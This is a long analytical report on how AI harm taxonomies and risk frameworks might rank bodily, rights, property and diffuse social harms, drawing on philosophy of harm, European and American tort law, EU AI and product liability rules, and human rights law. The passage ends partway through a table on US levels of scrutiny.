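# How AI harm taxonomies should weigh bodily, rights, property and diffuse social harms

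## What kinds of harm are being compared, and what does it mean to weigh them?

Artificial intelligence systems can injure people, breach their rights, cost them money and damage institutions on which a whole society relies. Governments, researchers and companies keep lists of these harms. A harm taxonomy sorts them into kinds and sometimes also scores how bad each one is. Such lists tend to put very different harms side by side. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries whose definitions many AI laws borrow, defines an "AI incident" as any event in which an AI system leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of labor and intellectual property law, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition provides no way to compare these harms, such as stolen money with a broken leg, and leaves open whether they can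 be compared at all. Courts, legislatures and regulators faced the same problem long before AI, and the AI lists can be judged against their answers.

### Harm as a setback to an interest

Much legal writing about harm starts from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. His *Harm and Self-Interest* adopts the orthodox legal view that to harm someone is to invade one of that person's interests. People have an interest in a thing when they gain or lose depending on how it fares. Wanting something does not by itself give a person an interest in it. A football fan who has placed no bet may long for a win, but a defeat leaves the fan disappointed and no worse off.

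Feinberg distinguished welfare interests from ulterior interests. Welfare interests are interests in the means a person needs for almost any goal, such as health and enough money to live on. Ulterior interests are the long-range goals themselves, such as raising a family or writing a book. The distinction suggests ranking welfare interests higher, since someone who loses their health loses the means to nearly everything else, while someone who loses one goal can often take up another. But health and financial sufficiency are both welfare interests, so the distinction gives no reason to rank losing one's health as worse than losing the money one needs to live on.

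In *Harm to Others* (1984), the first volume of his work on the limits of criminal law, Feinberg added the condition that the setback must also be wrongful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* gives two examples of setbacks this excludes. A professional who loses a tennis tournament, or an owner whose rival drives her out of business with a better product, may suffer terribly, but nobody has wronged them, so in Feinberg's sense nobody has harmed them. Critics reply that wrongfulness alone now seems to decide what counts as harm. If it does, they ask, why exclude wrongs that set back no one's interests?

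The condition matters for AI because many lists of AI harms omit it. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) includes labor market disruption among the risks of models that can do many different tasks. On Feinberg's test, a translator who loses her clients to a cheaper machine has been harmed only if someone acted wrongfully in the process, for instance by unlawfully copying her work to build the machine.

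A protected interest is one that the law guards against other people. Which interests deserve that protection is a moral and political question, as the criminologists Paoli and Greenfield stress in *Harm*, and the answer changes with how people live. In an example they borrow from the legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch and colleagues, burglary would matter much less if people slept in tents and owned most of their goods in common.

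### Four kinds of harm

Bodily harm is death, injury or illness. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the car's AI model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognized the victim too late.

A rights harm is a violation of a right such as privacy, equality or free expression, whether or not it causes bodily or financial loss. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) gives the example of a biased facial recognition system that leads to discrimination against people of color. She uses Feinberg's definition of harm and expressly includes the breach of a right, so the discrimination is a harm even if the police never arrest anyone because of it.

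Property and economic harms range from a smashed car to an emptied bank account. In 2019, fraudsters used a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, to cheat a British firm out of €220,000. Lawyers call a financial loss without physical injury or damage "pure economic loss", and many legal systems compensate it less readily than injuries or property damage.

A diffuse social harm is damage to shared conditions or institutions, or a loss spread so thinly that no single person's share is large or easy to prove. Smuha's example is voter manipulation, in which a campaign uses personal data to profile voters and send each one tailored messages. If this sways an election, it also affects people who never received a message, because they too live under the elected government.

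A single event can cause several kinds of harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax authorities used a risk prediction system that wrongly flagged thousands of families as fraudsters. The authorities cut off their payments and drove many of them into debt. Immigrant families suffered disproportionately because the system treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. The same decisions caused both an economic harm and a rights harm.

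Sometimes one harm leads to another. Suppose a chatbot reveals a woman's home address, and a violent former partner uses it to find and assault her. The leak is a privacy breach and the assault is a bodily harm. A company that rates privacy breaches as moderate and assaults as grave can rate the leak either way, depending on whether its staff look at the breach itself or at the assault it made possible. If they count both harms in full, they may count the assault twice. In its 2026 guidance on responsible AI, the OECD tells companies to consider that some risks enable others when deciding which to deal with first. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle how to count linked harms.

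### Individual, collective and societal harm

Bodily, rights, economic and social harms differ in what gets damaged. Smuha classifies harms by whose interest suffers. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as a man whom a facial recognition system singles out because of his skin color. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, who may not know one another. In this example, the group is all the people of color whom the system scans. Societal harm damages an interest of society at large. Everyone, whatever their color, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, even if the system never scans them.

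It is unclear whether a society can have interests of its own. Feinberg defined harm in terms of what a person has a stake in, and *Harm to Others* counts a tolerable social environment among each person's welfare interests. On that reading, damage to equality or to elections is a setback, perhaps a small one, to every member of the society. Smuha describes the interest in equality both as one that individuals share and as something over and above the sum of individual interests. If societal harm consists of many small setbacks to individuals, comparing it with a death depends on whether small harms add up. If the harm is to society itself, adding up individual harms will not give its weight, and someone has to assign that weight separately.

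Whatever it consists of, societal harm is hard to see. Smuha traces this to several features.

- It accumulates. One manipulative message or one biased decision may do society no noticeable damage, while millions of them do. Paoli and Greenfield find the same pattern in tax crime: a single case of VAT fraud costs the public no hospital or school, but widespread fraud might.
- It appears late, often long after people began to use the system, and it leaves no visible trace comparable to an oil spill.
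- It is hard to trace to a cause. Several firms may have built parts of one system, several employees may have had a hand in one decision, and many organizations may use similar systems at once.

The people with the best legal standing to object often have little reason to do so. Smuha names three problems that explain this. They may not know what the system did to them (the knowledge gap problem), their own loss may be too small to justify a complaint (the threshold problem), or they may have consented in return for a personal benefit (the egocentrism problem). One person's consent does not protect others whom the same data helps to harm.

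Uuk and colleagues found a similar picture in 86 academic papers, where systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. This is weaker support than it looks, because they set out to describe the literature without judging how plausible it is, and Smuha's paper was among those they used to design their search.

Diffuse social harms are hard to prove, so an assessor can err by demanding too much evidence or too little. An assessor who counts only what a victim can demonstrate will miss real damage to elections or courts. But one who accepts any plausible story of social decay cannot tell a serious threat from a vague worry, and could use the vague worry to justify restrictions that hurt identifiable people.

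### Severity, likelihood, breadth and reversibility

When people call one harm "worse" than another, they may be comparing severity (how bad the harm is if it happens), likelihood (the chance that it will happen), breadth (how many people it reaches) or reversibility (how fully the victims can be restored to where they were before).

Official definitions often merge these. The OECD guidance tells companies to judge severity by "scale" (how grave the impact is), "scope" (how many people it reaches) and "irremediable character", which makes breadth and reversibility parts of severity. Its example of large scale is an AI system that helps set the length of prison sentences. Its examples of large scope include a biased welfare system that leads to thousands of families losing financial aid. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity,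 and the US standards agency NIST uses a very similar formula.

Combining the factors is convenient, but the result can hide what went into it. Take an accident that has a 1 percent chance of poisoning a million people, and a defect that is certain to poison 10,000 people equally badly. The expected number of victims is the same:

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1 × 10,000 = 10,000

Yet in the first case there is a 99 percent chance that nobody gets hurt, and a small chance of a catastrophe that could overwhelm every hospital in the region. A reasonable person might count that difference for or against the first case. The sum also leaves out whether a harm can be reversed. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can recall a leaked face scan or bring back the dead.

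The OECD leaves companies to weigh an unlikely grave harm against a likely mild one. It says they should show that they monitor both and are ready to respond to whichever they consider more significant at the time.

### Sorting harms and ranking them

Ranking harms, as opposed to sorting them into kinds, means deciding which should take priority when a decision-maker cannot prevent them all. Feinberg treated the classification of harms as its own field of study, which he called "kakapoeics", and noted that writers disagreed about which types take priority in a conflict. Uuk and colleagues sorted without ranking. They listed their 13 categories alphabetically, from control to warfare, explaining that the relative importance of the risks may vary with context and time.

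Some rankings of harms are implicit. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as the law firm Latham & Watkins summarizes it, a company must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several countries) or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Read as a ranking, these deadlines place the failure of a power grid above a death. The law's text, in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, ties the general reporting period to the severity of the incident. But urgency probably explains part of the order, since a blackout may still be spreading when the report arrives.

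There are four main ways to rank harms openly, and an invented case helps to tell them apart. A company has time to fix only one of two faults before it launches its products. Unless fixed, the first will expose the home addresses of 10,000 customers, and the second will cause a household robot to break one person's wrist.

Lexical priority is a ranking in which any amount of the higher harm outweighs every amount of the lower, just as every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B in a dictionary. If bodily harm has lexical priority over privacy, the company fixes the robot, even if the leak exposed ten million addresses. In *Comparing Harms*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross discusses a starker case, in which killing one innocent person would end a vast number of minor headaches. Someone who gives life lexical priority over headaches would refuse, however many headaches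 the killing would end. For a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, the answer depends on how the two outcomes compare in value. But a company that applied lexical priority strictly would have to keep reducing ever smaller risks of a bruise before spending anything on privacy.

Graded protection is a looser approach that protects some interests more strongly than others, but a serious enough intrusion on a lesser interest can outrank a minor intrusion on a greater one. The best-known version comes from von Hirsch and the Swedish jurist Nils Jareborg, who in 1991 proposed a way to grade ordinary crimes against individuals. An assessor first identifies which of four interests a crime typically affects: physical integrity, material support and amenity, freedom from humiliation, or privacy and autonomy. The assessor then uses four levels of living standard to judge how far the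 crime lowers a standard victim's quality of life, and places the harm in one of five bands from grave to lesser. On this approach, a wrist injury that heals in six weeks might rank below a data leak that forces a family to move.

Paoli and Greenfield report several criticisms of the scheme, including that it rests on no moral theory and lacks a clear concept of probability. Its restriction to crimes with an immediate victim matters more for this report, because a person has a standard of living, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a court system or an election.

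An assessor using one common scale converts every harm into the same unit, usually money. Regulators do this for deaths with the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to preventing one expected death across many small risks. The company in the example would put a price on the wrist and on each exposed address, multiply the address price by 10,000, and fix whichever fault costs more. The method handles any mixture of harms if each has a price. The drug policy researchers Jonathan Caulkins and Peter Reuter put the difficulty as a question: "With what common unit can one denominate both battered children and burglaries?" Paoli and Greenfield add that harms which do not fit the unit tend to be left out of the total, so an analyst can end up treating them as unimportant without having decided that they are.

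Case-by-case balancing uses no fixed order. The decision-maker judges each situation on everything relevant to it. The English judge Patrick Devlin argued this way about which immoral acts the criminal law should punish. He appears to have thought abortion wrong, but still considered it relevant that much of its danger came from its being illegal, which left it to unskilled practitioners. A company balancing this way would want to know whose addresses were at risk. If many of the customers were women hiding from violent men, the leak might well come first.

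Balancing can take in facts like that, which a fixed ranking would miss, but it needs some basis for the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for Devlin, who based morality on a society's common beliefs yet gave great weight to privacy. He seems not to have thought that privacy would count for less if ordinary people stopped caring about it, but he had no explanation of why it wouldn't.

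### Why risk frameworks and refusal rules have to rank

A risk framework sets out which AI risks a government or company looks for, how it rates them and what it will do at each rating. No organization can deal with every risk at once, so the order in which it acts amounts to a ranking of harms. The rating scale also ranks harms. For example, the top severity level in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covers more than a million deaths, but also financial losses of $100 billion or more, global democratic collapse and a global loss of privacy.

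A refusal rule is a company's instruction about which requests its AI model must decline or answer only in part. A model that gives a user a stranger's home address may expose the stranger to assault, but refusing may fail a user who needs to deliver court papers or find a lost relative. Whoever writes the rule for that request ranks one of these harms above the other, even if they never write down a reason.

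## How does tort law rank injuries to body, dignity, property and wealth?

Tort law decides when a person who has injured someone else must pay compensation. Courts hear one claim at a time, so they don't have to rank harms directly, as a company must when it has time to fix only one of two faults. Their ranking shows in how easily each kind of claim succeeds. A moment's carelessness is enough to make a driver liable for a stranger's broken leg, but someone who carelessly causes a stranger to lose a business deal will usually owe nothing.

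### The European ranking

The most explicit ranking is in Article 2:102 of the Principles of European Tort Law, a model code without legal force that an international group of scholars published as a book in 2005. Life, bodily and mental integrity, human dignity and liberty rank highest and receive "the most extensive protection". Property rights come next, including rights in intangible property such as patents. Pure economic interests and contractual relationships come last, and their protection may be more limited. Magnus (2012) writes in *Principles of European Tort Law (PETL)* that national codes do not set out such a hierarchy, but that the courts of many countries, if not most, recognize one.

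Under the article, an interest gets more protection the more valuable, precisely defined and obvious it is. In *Recovery for Economic Loss in the European Union*, the Austrian lawyer Helmut Koziol, a founding member of the group, ranks rights of personality highest in value, property slightly lower, and the chance of a profit or of an enjoyable holiday near the bottom. Precision and obviousness matter to everyone who has to avoid doing the damage. A driver can see a pedestrian or a parked car and knows where each begins and ends, but can't see that the van in front is carrying the one spare part that will restart a factory. Koziol argues that people would lose an unreasonable amount of freedom if they had to look out for every stranger's financial plans.

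An interest can therefore rank low in tort law for reasons that have little to do with its importance. Trust in elections may be very valuable, but it is hard to define precisely, and most people could not tell which of their everyday acts would damage it.

The ranking affects how much protection each interest gets, but a higher-ranked interest does not always prevail over a lower one. Under the same article, an interest may get more protection against intentional harm than against carelessness, and courts must also consider the defendant's freedom of action and the public interest. A fraud that takes a pensioner's savings can therefore lead to liability where an unavoidable bump that bruises a passenger's elbow on a crowded train does not, even though savings rank below bodily integrity.

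The *German Civil Code (BGB)* lists protected interests without ranking them. Under section 823, anyone who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or "another right" must pay for the resulting damage. German courts have read "another right" to include a general right of personality, which protects dignity and privacy. The list does not include wealth as such, and the courts have not read "another right" to cover it.

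Under the German Civil Code, the victim of a pure economic loss must rely on provisions outside the list of protected interests in the first part of section 823. Section 826 applies if the defendant inflicted the loss intentionally and in a manner contrary to public policy. Section 824 covers untrue statements of fact that endanger someone's credit, and the second part of section 823 covers breaches of a statute meant to protect other people. A stranger who was honest but careless will often not be liable under any of these provisions. For the interests on the list, negligence is enough for liability, whether the defendant caused a death or damaged a bicycle.

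France has a much broader rule, under which anyone whose fault causes damage of any kind must repair it. Yet Koziol finds that even there, liability for pure economic loss differs noticeably from liability for injuries and property damage. This is some evidence that the ranking reflects a problem courts run into, and not just a drafting habit of German lawyers.

### The American version

American tort law comes mostly from court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practicing lawyers, summarizes them in "Restatements", which courts often follow. William Prosser, who led the work on the second Restatement of tort law, wrote that "the interest in freedom from bodily harm is given the greatest protection". Bublick (2009), in *A Restatement (Third) of Torts*, reports that Prosser supported this claim by noting that the law protects the body against deliberate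 injury, careless injury and sometimes even injury that was nobody's fault.

The third Restatement draws its main line between "physical harm", which includes damage to land and goods as well as to the human body, and economic or emotional harm. Proof that the defendant intended physical harm is enough for a basic case. If the harm is economic, the intended conduct must also be "improper". If it is emotional, the disturbance must be "severe". Bublick shows that economic harm needs the extra condition because ordinary competition would otherwise be wrongful. Someone who opens a pharmacy may know, and even hope, that it will take customers from the pharmacy down the road.

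The usual American position looks roughly like this, though states differ:

| Type of harm | If caused carelessly | If caused deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | Liability | Liability, unless there is a defense such as self-defense |
| Damage to property | Liability | Liability, unless there is a defense |
| Emotional distress alone | Liability in limited situations | Liability if the distress is severe and the conduct extreme |
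| Pure economic loss | Liability only where courts have recognized a specific duty | Liability if the conduct was also improper, as with fraud |

The widest gap in the table, as in the German code, is between physical damage, whether to body or property, and everything else. In one respect, tort law protects property more than the ranking suggests. A person who walks into a neighbor's yard, mistakenly believing it to be their own, commits trespass even if they harm nothing.

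European law can treat bodily injury and property damage differently when a judge decides how careful the defendant should have been. Magnus explains that under the Principles, the standard of care depends partly on the value of the interest at risk, the danger of the activity and the cost of precautions. Stacking crates badly may be negligent beside a school gate but not in a locked yard. There is even a duty to act for someone else's benefit when the harm would be serious and easy to prevent.

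### Emotional harm

Courts accept that fear and grief can be as bad as a physical injury, but they restrict claims for them when the defendant was merely careless. H2O's *Emotional and Economic Harms*, part of an open law casebook, lists three limits that American courts have used at times. Some courts have required the distress to have physical consequences, and others have required the victim to have been in the "zone of danger", close enough to be at risk themselves. For bystanders, courts have required a close relationship with the injured person, so a mother who watches a car hit her child may have a claim when a passing stranger does not.

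One worry behind the limits on emotional distress claims is fraud, since an X-ray can confirm a broken arm but not a nightmare. H2O suggests that the rules generally allow claims where courts expect distress to be especially acute and foreseeable, and asks students whether courts have got this right. The question is fair because a stranger who sees a child die may have nightmares for years, while a close relative may recover quickly.

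The European Principles put mental integrity in the top class, beside bodily integrity. The American limits on claims for mental harm probably reflect how hard the interest is to define and how easily others can overlook it, more than a belief that minds are worth less. Peace of mind is valuable but hard to delimit, and a careless driver cannot know how many people are watching from their windows.

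### Pure economic loss

The American "economic loss rule" restricts claims for lost money when the defendant was negligent. The rule is newer than people often assume. Ward Farnsworth, who led the American Law Institute's work on the subject, counted fewer than thirty American cases that used the phrase or "economic loss doctrine" before 1985, and more than 5,000 between then and 2015. Courts have stated the rule so broadly that they have needed a long list of exceptions, including one for fishermen.

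Farnsworth, in *The Economic Loss Rule*, defends a narrow version of the rule, under which one party to a contract can't sue the other in tort for pure economic loss caused by negligence in negotiating or performing it. Anyone injured by an exploding toaster can sue the seller in tort, but a buyer whose toaster merely doesn't work has to rely on the contract. The main exception allows clients to sue lawyers, accountants and other professionals, and the rule doesn't cover fraud.

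A related rule limits recovery by people who lose money because someone else was injured or had property damaged. If a trucker carelessly destroys a bridge, the bridge's owner can sue, but a restaurant on the far side that loses its customers generally cannot. In another of Farnsworth's cases, a bus runs over a hockey team's goalie, and the team's owner cannot recover the lost ticket revenue.

These rules apply only to money lost on its own. A victim who loses money because of an injury can usually claim the full amount. The commentary on the European Principles gives the example of a 14-year-old on a school ski trip who crashes into a multibillionaire rock star. The star suffers only a bruised face but misses a gala that would have paid €2 million. Losing the fee counts as damage because it results from the bruises, though the commentary presents this as a case where a court might reduce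 the award. If the boy had instead carelessly blocked the road to the gala, the star would have lost the same €2 million but would probably have had no claim.

### Defending property and damaging it

Tort law's different treatment of body and property is clearest when one person wants to sacrifice another's interest to protect their own. In *Katko v. Briney*, a couple owned an empty farmhouse that thieves had repeatedly broken into. They wired a shotgun to a bedroom door to fire at the legs of whoever opened it. Marvin Katko came to steal old bottles and fruit jars, and the gun blew away part of his leg. The jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld both in 1971. An owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure, unless the intruder also threatens someone's safety.

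Katko won even though he was a thief. The rule did not depend on the value of the goods, so a barn full of paintings would not have justified the gun either. This rule comes closer than any other in this area to giving bodily safety lexical priority over property, at least where the harm is grave. But it governs what an owner may deliberately do to an intruder, and does not require anyone to spend unlimited sums on preventing small risks of injury.

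A person in danger may also use someone else's property, and the owner may not send them away while their life is at risk. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock in Vermont, and the owner's employee untied it. The storm wrecked the boat and injured the family, and the court held that they could sue the owner.

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court made a shipowner pay for damage to a dock, even though it agreed that the crew had acted prudently. The steamship *Reynolds* had finished unloading at the dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw it against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take the food he needs to survive but should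 pay for it once he can.

The crew in *Vincent* deliberately saved a ship, so the case is not a pure contest between body and property. It matters for ranking because it shows that an interest can give way to another and still be compensated. The dock's owner had to accept the damage but was entitled to the $500. A simple ranking of harms can set an order of priority, but it leaves out what the party whose interest comes first owes the party whose interest comes second.

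### Why the size of an award is a different matter

It would be easy to assume that the higher interest earns the larger sum. In fact a lost building can cost a defendant far more than a death. Suppose that a careless contractor in Germany causes two fires. One destroys a warehouse worth €3 million. The other instantly kills a retired widow who supported nobody and had two adult children. For the warehouse, the contractor owes €3 million. For the death, section 844 of the civil code requires payment of the funeral costs, of support for any dependents, and of compensation for the emotional harm of people who were particularly close to the victim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has accepted about €10,000 per person as a guide for that last item. If the funeral cost €9,000, the total is:

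€9,000 + 2 × €10,000 = €29,000

This is about a hundredth of the sum for the warehouse. Before the legislature added the payment for emotional harm in 2017, the children would normally have received nothing for their grief unless it made them ill.

The figures are this far apart because damages are meant to put the claimant back where they were, as far as money can. A warehouse can be rebuilt, but the widow cannot be brought back, and because she is dead, she cannot claim for the loss of her own life. The law compensates her survivors for what they lost, which may be very little in money. Ranking interests by the size of awards would therefore wrongly suggest that the law values a warehouse more than the widow's life.

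The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code, base damages for a death on the support that survivors have lost. The legal economists Van den Bergh and Visscher consider this a serious mistake in their 2006 critique, also titled *The Principles of European Tort Law*. They argue that the victim's life was worth more than that to the victim, and that people who do not have to pay for the full loss will take too little care. They suggest a better guide would be the value of a statistical life, which most American studies of dangerous jobs then put between $3.8 million and $9.0 million.

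### The deterrence objection

Van den Bergh and Visscher also object to the ranking itself. For them, tort law exists to reduce the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them and of running the courts. They start from a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability p of an accident times the loss L it would cause:

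B < pL

Economists refine this by asking whether each extra precaution costs less than the expected loss it prevents. The formula doesn't distinguish between types of loss, so a euro of lost profit counts as much as a euro of damage to a building.

If the law ignores one kind of loss, people can have too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a contractor is about to dig near a power cable that serves several factories. A survey would cost €2,000 and remove a 1 percent chance of cutting the cable. Repairing the cable would cost €20,000, and the factories would lose €500,000 of production. The expected loss is 0.01 × €520,000 = €5,200, so the survey is worth its price. But if the factories cannot sue, the contractor expects to pay only 0.01 × €20,000 = €200, so it will skip the survey if it considers only its own costs.

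They do let courts consider the type of interest, but only as a rough estimate of the size of a loss that is difficult or expensive to measure. On this view, "bodily injury is worse than lost profit" is a rule of thumb, and a judge should drop it when better figures are available.

Part of the answer is that the factories can protect themselves by buying insurance against interruptions, installing a generator or negotiating terms with the power company. Farnsworth's main reason for the economic loss rule is that most financial losses arise from a transaction, so the victim could have considered the risk in advance and settled who would bear it. A pedestrian can't bargain with every driver. Money also compensates for a financial loss far better than for a lost limb, so insurance is a better remedy for the factory than for the pedestrian.

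A second reason is that financial losses spread. The factories' customers may lose sales for lack of parts, and so may the customers' customers. These losses may be foreseeable, but the contractor could not sensibly estimate their total. Farnsworth argues that such open-ended liability could push people to give up useful activities, and would add much litigation without a matching gain in safety.

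Van den Bergh and Visscher are less troubled by large total damages. In another example from the commentary on the Principles, an airport briefly exceeds its noise limit, and so many residents claim compensation that it might have to close. The commentary suggests that a court might reduce the damages. The two economists reply that if the residents' losses really are that large, perhaps the airport is in the wrong place. This reply is good where courts can count the victims and measure each one's loss, but much weaker for losses that pass from firm to firm.

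There is also an economic argument for treating lost profits differently. When the bridge falls, diners who would have gone to the first restaurant go to another one, so much of the first owner's loss is the second owner's gain. Similarly, if rival factories make up the missing production in the cable example, society loses less than €500,000, and the survey may not be worth €2,000. Farnsworth gives this argument little weight, partly because courts have not relied on it and partly because they also care about unjust transfers of wealth. But it does answer Van den Bergh and Visscher, since their formula is supposed to count losses to society as a whole.

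None of these reasons fits every case. Koziol discusses an objection by the tort scholars Jaap Spier and Olav Haazen, who think the rule would be hard to explain to the neighbors of an exploding oil mill, because a neighbor whose machine needs a cheap repair is compensated while one who loses a fortune in profits gets nothing. They add that most accidents do not set off a chain of losses. Koziol replies that the number of possible claimants matters more than the size of any one loss, and that the law should protect economic interests where that number is small or the parties have a special relationship. Courts already do much of this. For example, if a company uses a careless audit to persuade a particular investor, the accountant may have to compensate that investor.

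The strongest reasons for putting wealth last concern which losses lawsuits handle well, and they do not show that losing money is a minor harm. Farnsworth calls the thought that "it's only money" mostly nonsense and points to the victims of Bernard Madoff's fraud. A serious financial loss can be far worse than a slight injury. This limits what an AI company can borrow from tort law. When its engineers choose which fault to fix, they aren't exposing anyone to endless lawsuits, and the people at risk may have no contract with the company and no insurance. The economic loss rule therefore gives the engineers no reason to rank a fault that empties bank accounts below one that causes bruises.

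### AI under the EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even without proof that they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. Its Recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes.

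Article 6 limits the kinds of damage that count:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

People can therefore claim compensation when a faulty diagnostic system injures them or a faulty storage program erases their family photographs. The 1985 directive set no minimum for injury claims but covered property damage only above €500. The new directive removes that threshold, which was one of the few numerical distinctions product liability law made between injury and property damage.

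According to Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive. It therefore does not cover an investment program that loses a customer's savings or a hiring system that rejects women because of their sex. Victims may have claims under other laws, which the directive leaves in place. EU data protection law, for example, provides compensation for breaches, including for non-financial harm. But victims of discrimination cannot rely on the directive's no-fault liability.

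The directive orders harms differently from Article 2:102 of the Principles, which puts human dignity in the top class, above property. Under the directive, a person can claim for a scratched table but not for a humiliating act of discrimination. EU lawmakers deal with discrimination in separate laws, so its absence here doesn't mean they value property more. But a company that took its list of AI harms from product liability law alone would miss most rights harms, and if it used the list as a ranking, it would rank dignity far too low.

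Two women whose addresses leak through the same chatbot fault can have very different claims under the directive, depending on what somebody else does next. If the chatbot reveals one woman's address to a violent former partner, the leak alone is outside the directive. If he finds and assaults her, she has a personal injury, and his part in it does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. She would still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

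### Deaths and chatbots

American families have sued chatbot makers for wrongful death, a claim that lets survivors seek compensation for a death. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offered companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Both families allege that the chatbot was a defective product and that the company was negligent.

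The ranking helps such families because, as Farnsworth explains, the duty not to injure people physically exists independently of any contract, unless the contract contains an explicit and enforceable disclaimer. If a chatbot's bad advice had cost a user only money, the company could argue that its terms of service, which users normally accept, govern the dispute.

The main difficulties in these cases are deciding whether a chatbot is a product, whether its output is protected speech, and whether it caused a user's suicide, none of which depends on how tort law ranks the injury. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with several others, so no jury decided it.

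Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and the other three came from living users who alleged psychological harm. Limits on emotional distress claims may restrict these users' recovery even if they prove that the same kind of fault caused their harm.

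## How do constitutions rank rights against one another and against public goods?

Constitutions and human rights treaties mainly limit governments, whereas tort law governs what private people owe each other. They in effect rank rights by how strong a reason a government needs to interfere with each one. A few rights can't be interfered with for any reason, while others, such as the freedom to run a business without regulation, can be limited for almost any reason.

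### Absolute and qualified rights

The Council of Europe's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2014) is the amended text of a 1950 treaty that binds 46 countries. Article 3 bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, with no exceptions. Article 15 lets a government suspend many of its duties under the treaty in a war or an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but it can never suspend this ban, which is why lawyers call the right absolute.

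Privacy and free expression are qualified rights under Articles 8 and 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A government may interfere with them if the interference has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims. These include public safety, health and the rights of others, so a government can cite either a danger to one person or a diffuse social harm.

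Governments added a right to property to the European Convention on Human Rights in a separate protocol in 1952. The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's *Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the ECHR* reproduces the wording, which gives the state more room to limit this right. The state may take possessions "in the public interest" and pass such laws "as it deems necessary" to control their use. In practice, judges also look for a fair balance between the owner and the public, but they give governments a lot of leeway on economic policy.

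So far the order resembles tort law's, with the person first and wealth last. The right to life is an exception, because Article 2 allows the state to kill when force is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence. A police officer may therefore shoot a man who is about to murder a hostage, but may not torture him to learn where a second hostage is. Death is usually a greater loss than an hour of pain, so the absolute ban on torture cannot rest on severity alone.

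In 2002 Magnus Gäfgen abducted an 11-year-old boy in Frankfurt, and the police arrested him without finding the child. Believing that the boy might still be alive, an officer threatened Gäfgen with intolerable pain. Gäfgen revealed the boy's location within about ten minutes, but he had already killed him. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had been trying to save the boy's life but still held that the threat was inhuman treatment, which Article 3 bans. A German court had already convicted two officers but imposed only suspended fines, treating their motive as a mitigating factor.

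In DIGNITY's *Torture can never be justified*, the human rights lawyer Natasa Mavronicola explains that the boy had rights too, and the police had a positive obligation to protect him as well as a negative obligation not to ill-treat anyone, but the negative obligation is the absolute one. This makes practical sense because a government can always refrain from torture, however many people are in danger, but it cannot always protect everyone, since protection takes officers and money that other people also need. An absolute ban on an act therefore avoids the endless spending on ever smaller risks that lexical priority can require.

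Courts do some weighing before they apply the ban. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) explains that ill-treatment must normally reach a minimum level of severity, which depends on its duration, its effects and sometimes the victim's age, sex or health. Injuries from a careless accident do not count.

This threshold is now a political issue. In May 2026 the 46 governments adopted a declaration on migration in Chișinău, Moldova. Euronews (2026) reports that it calls the ban absolute but the assessment of minimum severity "relative", which repeats what the judges had already held. Needleman (2026) notes in *The Chișinău Declaration* that the text is not legally binding, though such declarations can carry political weight. Governments still have an obvious reason to argue for a higher threshold, since they cannot argue for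 an exception.

### American levels of scrutiny

American judges rank rights through "levels of scrutiny", which set how much a government must show to defend a law. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc., et al. v. Paxton, Attorney General of Texas* (2025) describes how these levels apply to speech. Judges apply the most lenient level to ordinary economic regulation.

| Level | Typical law | What can save the law |
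|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Economic regulation; bans on unprotected speech such as fraud | Any conceivable facts that would make the law a rational choice |
| Intermediate | Laws that burden speech without targeting its content | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary |
| Strict | Laws that target speech for its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

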